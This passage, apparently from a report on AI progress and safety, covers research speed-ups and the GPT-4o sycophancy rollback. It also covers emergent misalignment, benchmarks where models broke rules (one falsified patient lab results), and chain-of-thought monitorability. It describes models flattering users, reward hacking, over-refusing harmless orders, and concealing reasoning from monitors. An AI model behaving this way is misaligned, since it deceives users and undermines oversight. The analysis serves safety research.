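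Outsiders can't easily check any of this. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI does, and that outside estimates would be far less reliable. They suggest that if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, governments should reconsider any plans that assume slow progress. Such a threshold would work only if companies measured the share in the same way. Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to be reluctant to publish their figures because of competition and possible regulation.

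### How much a partial speed-up helps

Suppose a development cycle takes 12 months, and 40% of it consists of steps that AI can't shorten, such as training runs. AI makes everything else ten times faster. If *f* is the fixed share and *s* is the speed-up of the rest, the new length as a fraction of the old one is

*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s* = 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10 = 0.46.

The cycle falls to 46% of its original length, or about five and a half months. The overall speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.2 times. Computer engineers call this relation Amdahl's law.

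| Speed-up of the flexible 60% | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 8.4 months | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 5.5 months | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 4.9 months | 2.5 |
| unlimited | 4.8 months | 2.5 |

The same calculation shows how a feedback loop can weaken. If each new model made the flexible work ten times faster, the first would shorten the cycle by about six and a half months, the second by less than three weeks and the third by two days. After the first improvement, shortening the fixed steps by a quarter would help more than the second tenfold improvement, cutting the cycle from 5.5 months to 4.3.

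Nobody has published the share of a leading model's development time that AI can't shorten. GPT-4's training run took about three of the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or 9%. If AI could shrink everything else to nothing, development would be up to 11 times faster. But OpenAI also needed a new supercomputer and large trial runs, and AI can't make those arbitrarily fast.

The fixed steps also take up a larger share of the cycle as the rest shrinks. In the example, their share rises from 40% to 87%. If outside safety testing is one of these steps, it will increasingly look like the reason a release is late, even though it takes no longer than before.

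### The argument from computing power

The strongest reason to expect a large fixed share is that AI research needs experiments, which require chips. A company that suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers would have far more ideas, but it couldn't test any more of them. If the new researchers were AI models, they would also need chips to run on, and the company might have to take those from its experiments.

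ASI-Arch fits this view. Xu and colleagues found that the number of designs that beat DeltaNet rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments. They present this as good news because more computing power reliably brings more discoveries, but it also suggests that they would have found fewer designs with fewer chips. The count overstates progress because it can include designs that beat DeltaNet but don't improve on those already found.

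Economic models differ on how binding the limit is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the equation

speed of research = *φ* × √(computing power for research),

where *φ* is the productivity of the AI models that do the research. In his scenario *φ* rises tenfold between the point at which AI fully automates software engineering and the point at which it surpasses the top human experts. With the same chips, research then goes ten times faster. To get the same result from chips alone, a company would need 100 times as many. This model has no ceiling like the 2.5 times in the table, because better researchers make every experiment more productive. Both the square root and the tenfold rise are assumptions, so the equation can't settle the question.

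The disagreement is therefore about whether better thinking can replace experiments. The most direct way it might do so is by choosing experiments more carefully. When Liu and colleagues removed the agents' different backgrounds, the best design scored 0.54 on the paper's combined measure instead of 1.04, even though this version of the team trained slightly more designs. This suggests that how the agents worked mattered as well as how much computing they used, but the comparison is between single searches, so luck could explain some of the difference.

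Researchers can also run smaller experiments, as ASI-Arch did with its 20-million-weight models. This works only if results from small models carry over to large ones, and they didn't for MiniMax's hybrid attention. A search limited to small models could underrate designs like the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

Although its AI researchers were stronger, the 2026 search used about four times as much computation as ASI-Arch's exploration stage. It trained 28 times fewer designs, but each run used more than 100 times as much computation.

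A third approach replaces some experiments with simulation. Playtech describes Dream-RSI, a Google DeepMind method that builds simulators from records of earlier searches and uses them to compare thousands of search strategies without repeating expensive experiments. These simulators are probably least reliable for designs unlike any in their records, which are the designs most likely to bring a large change.

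AI can also free up chips by making software more efficient, as AlphaEvolve did. The published savings are around 1%, far too small to change the argument, though many such savings at one company could add up.

Companies are also buying more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, in line with the growth of training runs since the early 2010s. In his equation, that doubles the speed of research every year, even if the AI models doing the research don't improve. Anyone estimating AI's contribution has to subtract this speedup first, or they will credit the models with progress that came from the extra chips.

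## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and safety changes between versions

A developer can change how a product behaves without a new base model or any help from AI. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The rollout took two days. OpenAI took two more days to conclude that the new version flattered users, and about another day to restore the old one.

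### The update, day by day

OpenAI published its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed three days later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's pursuit of human approval above all else. The April version praised almost any idea. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI acknowledged could be a safety problem for users who rely on ChatGPT emotionally.

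GPT-4o had already received several updates of this kind since its launch in May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes to post-training separately and then combine them in a single model. The April changes concerned user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

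A simplified reward with two parts shows how that could happen:

reward = (1 − *a*) × main score + *a* × user approval

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *a*, the weight on approval, is 0.3, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.71 to 0.69. If *a* is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. The scores are equal when *a* is one-third, so a small change in the weighting can reverse the direction of training in every conversation of this type.

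| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began the rollout. |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout finished. |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version. |
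| Tuesday 29 April | Sam Altman announced that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it that day. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published its second account. |

The Decoder reported Altman's announcement in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users (an A/B test). The safety checks, which OpenAI runs before such trials, mainly looked for direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI gave the automated and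 A/B test results more weight than these impressions and launched the update.

The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. A model trained to win approval will get good ratings even if it has become worse in other ways.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them precisely. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

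OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on the cause. The first attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback, while the second attributes it to several changes and calls this an early assessment. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it because OpenAI published no before-and-after measurement of sycophancy and no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

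### Why narrow training can have wide effects

The new reward applied to ordinary conversations of all kinds, so its widespread effects are not surprising. Jan Betley and colleagues found a case that is harder to explain when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers suggested violence as a quick way to make money, and others called for the end of humanity. Researchers call this spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones emergent misalignment.

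*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on bad advice in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on good advice for the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when o3-mini, a reasoning model, was trained with reinforcement learning, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer.

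Part of the explanation is that a network uses the same weights for everything. Under an error-correcting rule like the perceptron's, a training step that corrects an error *e* on the inputs *x* adds *η* × *e* × *x* to a unit's weights. The unit's weighted total for a different prompt *x*′ then changes by

*η* × *e* × (*x* · *x*′),

where the dot product compares the two lists as attention compares a query with a key. If a coding request is (1, 1, 0) and a medical question is (1, 0, 1), the product is 2 for the coding request with itself and 1 for the two together. Training on code therefore shifts the medical answer half as much as the coding answer. The size of the side effect depends on what the two prompts have in common inside the network.

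Wang and colleagues looked for this common element in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. From 2.1 million patterns they selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most important one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains that a language model learns many personas, or types of people, from its training text. On this view, training on 6,000 bad answers changes which persona the model uses, and this affects its answers on every subject.

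It is still odd that the model doesn't learn only to write bad code. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper, reports that a model can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general behaviour is more stable and efficient. A commenter on the related LessWrong post, *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, suggests a reason. A model following a narrow rule such as "give bad advice only on medicine" sometimes misses a medical question, and training penalises large errors heavily, even when they are rare. Suppose the narrow model gives the trained answer a probability of 0.9 in 95% of cases but only 0.001 in the rest. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of those probabilities, is 0.45. A model that is always moderately bad, giving the trained answer a probability of 0.7 every time, has a lower loss of 0.36.

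In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects, so a developer's judgment that a change is too small to matter is weak evidence.

Measurements of the effect vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after narrow training in medicine, 34.5% in finance and 27.3% in sports, based on 1,344 answers from each model. But Craig Dickson's 2025 study of open-weight models found a rate well under 1%, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

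To make results comparable, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets under the same conditions. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training and expressed each change as a share of the possible worsening:

change = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A rise from 50% to 70% therefore counts as 0.4. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3, which had also lost some of its general ability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Insecure code, the kind of data used in the original study, produced a score of zero on that study's eight main questions but made the models more discriminatory, a change that a developer asking only those questions would have missed.

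The two newest models changed least, possibly because developers have learned to make models more robust. However, Qwen3.8 is a hybrid in which only 16 of the 64 layers use full attention. The fine-tuning did not change the parts of the other 48 layers that pass information between tokens, so it may have had less effect on this design. Results about the durability of safety training in ordinary transformers may not hold for hybrids.

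Realistic training gives mixed results as well. When a model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring of real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. Anthropic, however, reported broad misalignment from similar cheating in its production training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed up on that result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. These experiments show that narrow training can have wide effects, but not how often ordinary updates have such effects.

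### Are newer versions safer?

If each new version kept the safety properties of the last and added to them, frequent releases would improve safety. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, since updated with models from 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether new versions do this. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives a model a computer, a job, some rules and a target that it can't honestly reach. In one scenario, the model must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

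There are 40 scenarios. Each has one version that orders the model to reach the target and another that only makes the target attractive. Four leading models judged the runs, and none of them counted in the final scores for its own. Li and colleagues compared nine models with predecessors from 2025:

| Family | Versions | Old violation rate | New violation rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
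|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) |
| MiniMax | M2 → M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) |
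| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) |

Violation rates fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance. The average rate rose by 1.3 points, which is practically no change. Violations became less severe in GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro. The scenarios are artificial and no human checked the judges' scores, so the rates are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in real use. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because the same judges scored both versions on the same scenarios.

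How the models were built may explain the GPT result. GPT-5.5 apparently had a new base model, so OpenAI would have had to repeat its safety training. But comparing one pair of models isn't enough to show that this caused the increase.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) found a more encouraging trend, with newer models generally safer than older ones. They put 72 models in charge of a simulated care robot and gave each one 270 harmful orders, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed. The models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average, with individual rates from 6.3% to 98.1%. The rank correlation between release date and violations was −0.612, where −1 would mean that every newer model was safer than every older one. Claude and GPT models improved steadily, while the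 trend in Gemini and Qwen was weaker or uneven.

Within the Claude family, the models with fewer violations also tended to refuse more harmless orders. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of them.

The two studies mostly measure different things. A care robot ordered to hurt someone only has to refuse, which safety training has long taught models to do. In ODCV-Bench, nobody asks for anything wrong, and the model has to decide by itself to give up on its target. GPT-5.5 broke the rules in 25.0% of runs when it only had an incentive to meet the target and in 17.5% when the instructions demanded that it do so, perhaps because the direct order made it more cautious. Eight of the other eleven current models showed the opposite pattern, so this can't be the whole explanation. The models didn't lack the knowledge to behave better either, as GPT-5.5 later judged 14 of its own 17 bad runs unethical.

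The studies also cover different stretches of time. Nakao and Takemoto's models date from January 2024 to April 2026 and include some very weak early ones, such as a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that violated medical ethics in 93.3% of cases. A long-run trend like theirs leaves room for many exceptions. If dates and violation rates follow a joint bell curve, the chance that the newer of two randomly chosen models is safer is

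½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π, with *r* = 2 sin(π*ρ* ÷ 6),

where *ρ* is the size of the rank correlation. For 0.612 the chance is 72%. Among proprietary models alone, where the correlation was −0.403, it is 64%. Nine comparisons would then produce about three increases, not far from the four in ODCV-Bench. Successive versions are also closer in age than random pairs, so exceptions should be more common among them.

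Safety can therefore improve over several years even if any single update has a substantial chance of making it worse. Customers of a company that releases a model every few weeks will go through many such updates.

Variants made by other developers are no more predictable. Nakao and Takemoto found that only seven of 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their general-purpose counterparts. Even the same model can behave very differently on two similar tasks. Across the models in ODCV-Bench, 66.7% of runs involved violations when the task was to prepare statistics for a journal article, but only 4.5% did when the statistics were for a grant application. A successor could easily pass one of these tests and fail the other.

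### Undoing a bad change

OpenAI could withdraw the April update because it ran ChatGPT on its own computers. About five days passed between the update reaching its first users and the end of the rollback, and restoring the old model took only one of those days. Earlier detection would have shortened people's exposure more than a faster rollback would have. The emergency change to the system prompt was quicker than the rollback, but it only reduced the problem.

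A rollback requires an earlier version that the developer still has and trusts. This requirement was easy to meet for GPT-4o because the fault began in one update. If a fault had built up over several versions, or had gone unnoticed for months, the last safe model might be much less capable, and customters might resist going back. A rollback also can't reverse decisions that people made on the model's advice.

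The alternative is to retrain the faulty model. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, which suggests that repairing a model can be as quick as damaging it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found almost immediate recovery at first, but traced much of it to differences in the length of the training answers. With the lengths evened out, the researchers could repeatedly misalign models and repair them. Domingues and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which some repairs only hid the problem, so that the models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training. A developer in a hurry could mistake a hidden fault for a repaired one, a risk that restoring the old weights avoids.

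None of these remedies works fully once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer can't delete or replace the copies people have downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it. People can also undo an open-weight model's safety training for a small fraction of the cost of building the model. The developer therefore has to find serious faults before publication, whereas a company that hosts its model can still correct them after release.

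A hospital that runs an open-weight model can keep the exact version it has tested, whereas ChatGPT's users received the April update without warning. Privacy rules may leave some hospitals little choice but to use an open-weight model, since they restrict sending patient data to outside companies. In the care-robot tests, however, open-weight models had a median violation rate of 72.8%, compared with 23.7% for proprietary models.

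## Readable reasoning and other safety properties tied to a design

The flattery in GPT-4o came from post-training, so OpenAI could remove it by restoring the older weights. Some safety properties, however, depend on how a network computes, and a developer who changes the design may lose them in every later model. The best-studied example is readable reasoning, a chain of thought that people or other programs can check for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that this checking had become harder with GPT-6 Astra.

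### Why models write out their reasoning

In an ordinary transformer, information moves from the first layer to the last and never back. The only route from a late layer to an early one is through text, because the model reads each token it has written when it produces the next. If a calculation needs *N* steps in sequence, and each of the model's *D* layers can do one, then

passes through the network ≥ *N* ÷ *D*.

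Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* says leading models have roughly 100 layers. Such a model needs at least ten passes to do a calculation of 1,000 steps, and it writes at least nine tokens along the way. In practice it needs many more passes, because each token holds so little information. One token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers.

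The architecture explains why a model has to write out its reasoning, but people can read that reasoning because of how the model was trained. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to use words in their usual senses. Reinforcement learning then typically rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly push the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between models needing to reason out loud and merely tending to. A model has to write out its reasoning to do a hard task, but on an easy one it may do so only because it tends to. That tendency is a weaker basis for safety because training can change it.

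A model's written reasoning often reveals plans that its final answer leaves out. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" when exploiting flaws in their scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Investigators also relied on written reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

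But a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later work found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them, so omitting it isn't always concealment.

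Seeing a model's reasoning can make a monitor miss more violations. In a British government simulation, also reported by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or an explanation, so the result is more a warning about this pair of models than a general measure.

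### The argument that this property is fragile

Korbak and 40 co-authors, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued in July 2025 that developers should protect readable reasoning. They reasoned that the most serious harms probably require long planning, that long planning in a transformer has to pass through text, and that people can usually understand the text. Each step of this argument could fail. Some dangerous acts need little thought, particularly once people trust AI systems with important tasks, and harmless-looking text can accompany harmful reasoning elsewhere in the network.

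More reinforcement learning could weaken the third step. Pretraining ties a model's language to human usage, but a reward for correct answers doesn't, so the text might drift into private shorthand during long reinforcement learning runs.

Pressure on the reasoning itself is a more direct danger. Suppose a developer adds a grade for the written steps:

reward = answer score + *b* × reasoning score.

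A model might earn full marks for its answer, 1 point, by cheating. Its reasoning scores 0 if the text admits the cheating and 1 if it looks innocent, and this score is multiplied by *b* and added to the answer's point. With *b* = 0, both versions earn 1. With *b* = 0.2, the admission still earns 1 but the innocent-looking text earns 1.2, so training favours the less informative text without discouraging the cheating.

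Korbak and colleagues add that pressure on the reasoning can be indirect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers people like may also change its reasoning. Developers can also create this pressure by accident when they use the reasoning to find and fix faulty training tasks. The faults that remain are the ones the reasoning did not reveal, and over many runs this could select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

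The last danger is that a new architecture could remove the need for models to reason in text. A developer might be unable to undo that change without a new base model.

### Reasoning in internal numbers

Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion weights published in early 2025, is an example of such an architecture. It feeds the output of a central block of layers back into the same block before it produces any text. The Decoder's *Huginn* explains that the number of repetitions varied randomly from one to 64 during training, so the model learned to work with different amounts of computation.

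Repeating one operation can improve an answer without using words. For example, we can approximate the square root of 2 by starting with *x* = 1 and repeatedly replacing *x* with (*x* + 2 ÷ *x*) ÷ 2, which gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. A model that reasons in text would write down each number, while a looped model could keep the earlier ones internal and write only the last. Its actual internal states are long lists of numbers, which are harder to read than the numbers in this example.

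A loop increases the depth of the calculation without adding layers:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × layers in the loop.

In Astral Codex Ten's example, data passes through a four-layer network in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4. Layers 1 and 4 run once and layers 2 and 3 run three times, so the depth is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

Huginn did better on some mathematics tests than open models with twice as many weights, though it was far behind the best models of its time. Its developers hoped it could capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning would have trouble following reasoning of this kind.

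In theory, the approach could go much further. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows how a looped network could do *L* consecutive steps internally and write one token to summarise them. With *L* = 50, a chain of 1,000 steps would leave only 20 tokens. The construction proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Pretraining alone may not, because next-token prediction gives the network no direct guidance on the hidden steps.

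### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledged that the model had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers were less able to detect aspects of its behaviour, such as an intention to do harm. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. The company had found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text.

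OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. This is encouraging, but if the flags came partly from reading the reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor rather than because it behaved better.

The outlook had been better six months earlier, in March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* argued that models would find it hard to disguise reasoning they could barely control. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about the form of its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A safety argument that depends on models lacking an ability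 may hold for only a few releases, because newer models may gain that ability.

Much of the public dispute concerned Astra's architecture. The news site The Information reported that part of the model used looped layers, a technique also known as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains the commercial motive in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reporting that looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation in some studies. The Universal Transformer had already reused a single layer in 2018, so the adoption lag was about eight years from that paper and a year and a half from Huginn.

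Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He said the depth of its current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. A loop that doubles a model's depth reduces its need for text no more than building it with twice as many layers would, which nobody had treated as a safety violation. By the earlier formula, a 1,000-step calculation takes five passes with 200 layers, instead of ten with 100. If a developer looped all 100 layers ten times, the calculation would fit into one pass and require no text.

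Critics accepted much of this but worried about what would come next. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Every extra loop requires more computation on every token, and the difficulty of training hidden steps limits how far developers can go for now, but neither would stop a developer who found a better training method.

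Experiments on small models give architecture only part of the blame. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested Ouro, a family of looped models from the Chinese company ByteDance in which the user can change the number of loops. They gave the models hints and checked whether the reasoning acknowledged them, using the measure

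score = share of correct answers that credit the hint ÷ share that the hint must have caused,

with a maximum of 1. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time with a hint and 40% without it, the hint must have caused at least half of the correct answers. If the reasoning credits it in 30% of them, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%.

Under a stress test that encouraged concealment, the smaller Ouro model's score fell on three of eight tasks as the loops increased:

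| Subject of the questions | 4 loops (the default) | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The comparison within Ouro is cleaner than the one between looped and ordinary models, because the weights stay the same and only the number of loops changes. But it covers only one family of small models, and eight loops is twice the number those models normally use.

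Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that architecture was one of several factors affecting how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. Base models that predicted text better were also better at reasoning without a written chain of thought, and some changes of architecture improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The March study found that reinforcement learning sharply reduced this control, so the effect probably depends on the model and the kind of training.

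They expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable. Both of their measures are indirect, and Inc. Russia notes that in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. Still, an outside body, the UK AI Security Institute, has reached a similar conclusion. Its December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

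In one independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. This means there are more tasks that Astra can solve without written reasoning, even if it usually produces it.

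### Inspecting the network itself

If the text becomes less informative, researchers can try to read the network's internal activity, which is the aim of interpretability research. Interpretability methods have remained in use through several changes of architecture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers first visualised what the filters in AlexNet had learned. They then applied similar methods to recurrent networks and found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

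How well a method transfers to a new design probably depends on how much it relies on the details of the old one. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is negative, from a layer's activity. It needs only a list of numbers, which every neural network produces. A map showing which words attend to which can only be made for layers that use attention, so it can't be made for the Mamba layers of a hybrid model.

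In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo, Thomas Marshall and Nora Belrose took three kinds of tool developed for transformers and tested them on two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV. The first steers a model by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity, the second translates the activity of middle layers into predicted words, and the third looks for knowledge that a model has been trained to misreport. Most of the tools worked, and the recurrent networks' compact memory made some of them more effective. The study appeared about four months after the Mamba paper, so adapting the tools did not take long.

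The models they tested were small, however, and only the method carried over, not the findings. Researchers have to train new probes for each new base model and check again what its internal patterns mean. OpenAI's "toxic persona" pattern, for instance, was a finding about GPT-4o. Looped models are harder still to interpret, because the same layer may do different work on its first and fifth passes. Barez and colleagues still listed transfer beyond transformers as an open problem in November 2026. Interpretability is therefore a doubtful replacement for readable text in a new architecture, at least during the architecture's first months of use.

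### Preserving or improving a safety property

Developers can choose to preserve a safety property. OpenAI's policy is to keep written reasoning away from the automated graders used in reinforcement learning, which sets *b* to zero in the earlier equation. The policy has failed at least once, when OpenAI accidentally graded some reasoning. OpenAI investigated and concluded that substantial harm to monitorability was unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused him.

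To protect monitorability, developers also need to measure it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a method that needs few resources, in which a language model grades reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what is needed to reach the answer). In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) published most of the data from OpenAI's own tests. If such scores show monitorability falling during training, a developer can return to an earlier version of the weights, as Korbak and colleagues suggested.

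It may also be possible to restore the property. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. For a single answer, one can measure this as

information = ln(probability of the output given the reasoning ÷ probability without it).

If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Reasoning unrelated to the output scores zero. Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. This doesn't show that the method could restore what Astra lost, because these were test models and text can predict an answer well without revealing every motive behind it.

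Keeping a model's reasoning readable can cost money. Inc. Russia reports OpenAI's finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. A company with millions of users would pay for that computation on every answer, while its competitors might not.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper, want the whole industry to accept such tradeoffs. In an open letter in October 2026, they asked companies to stop making changes that further reduce monitorability for as long as safety depends on it. OpenAI had dismissed the three shortly before and said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they disputed. The company denied that it had dismissed them because of their safety concerns.

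Korbak and colleagues warned against protecting readable reasoning unconditionally. Supervising the reasoning steps directly might make a model reason more safely, and that gain could outweigh some loss of monitorability. A new architecture could likewise make a model safer but harder to monitor, or it could improve both. Barez and colleagues survey networks designed for inspection, including some in which training sets most weights to zero. A researcher has a realistic chance of tracing what a unit does if it has five incoming connections instead of 5,000, whether or not the model writes out its reasoning.

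## Safety testing when releases come weeks apart

A developer that wants to preserve a safety property has to check it in every new version. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In autumn 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio reported a serious fault after four days, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week later. Building new tests and confirming repairs independently can take much longer, so these steps are the most likely to be unfinished when the next version is released.

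### How long testers get

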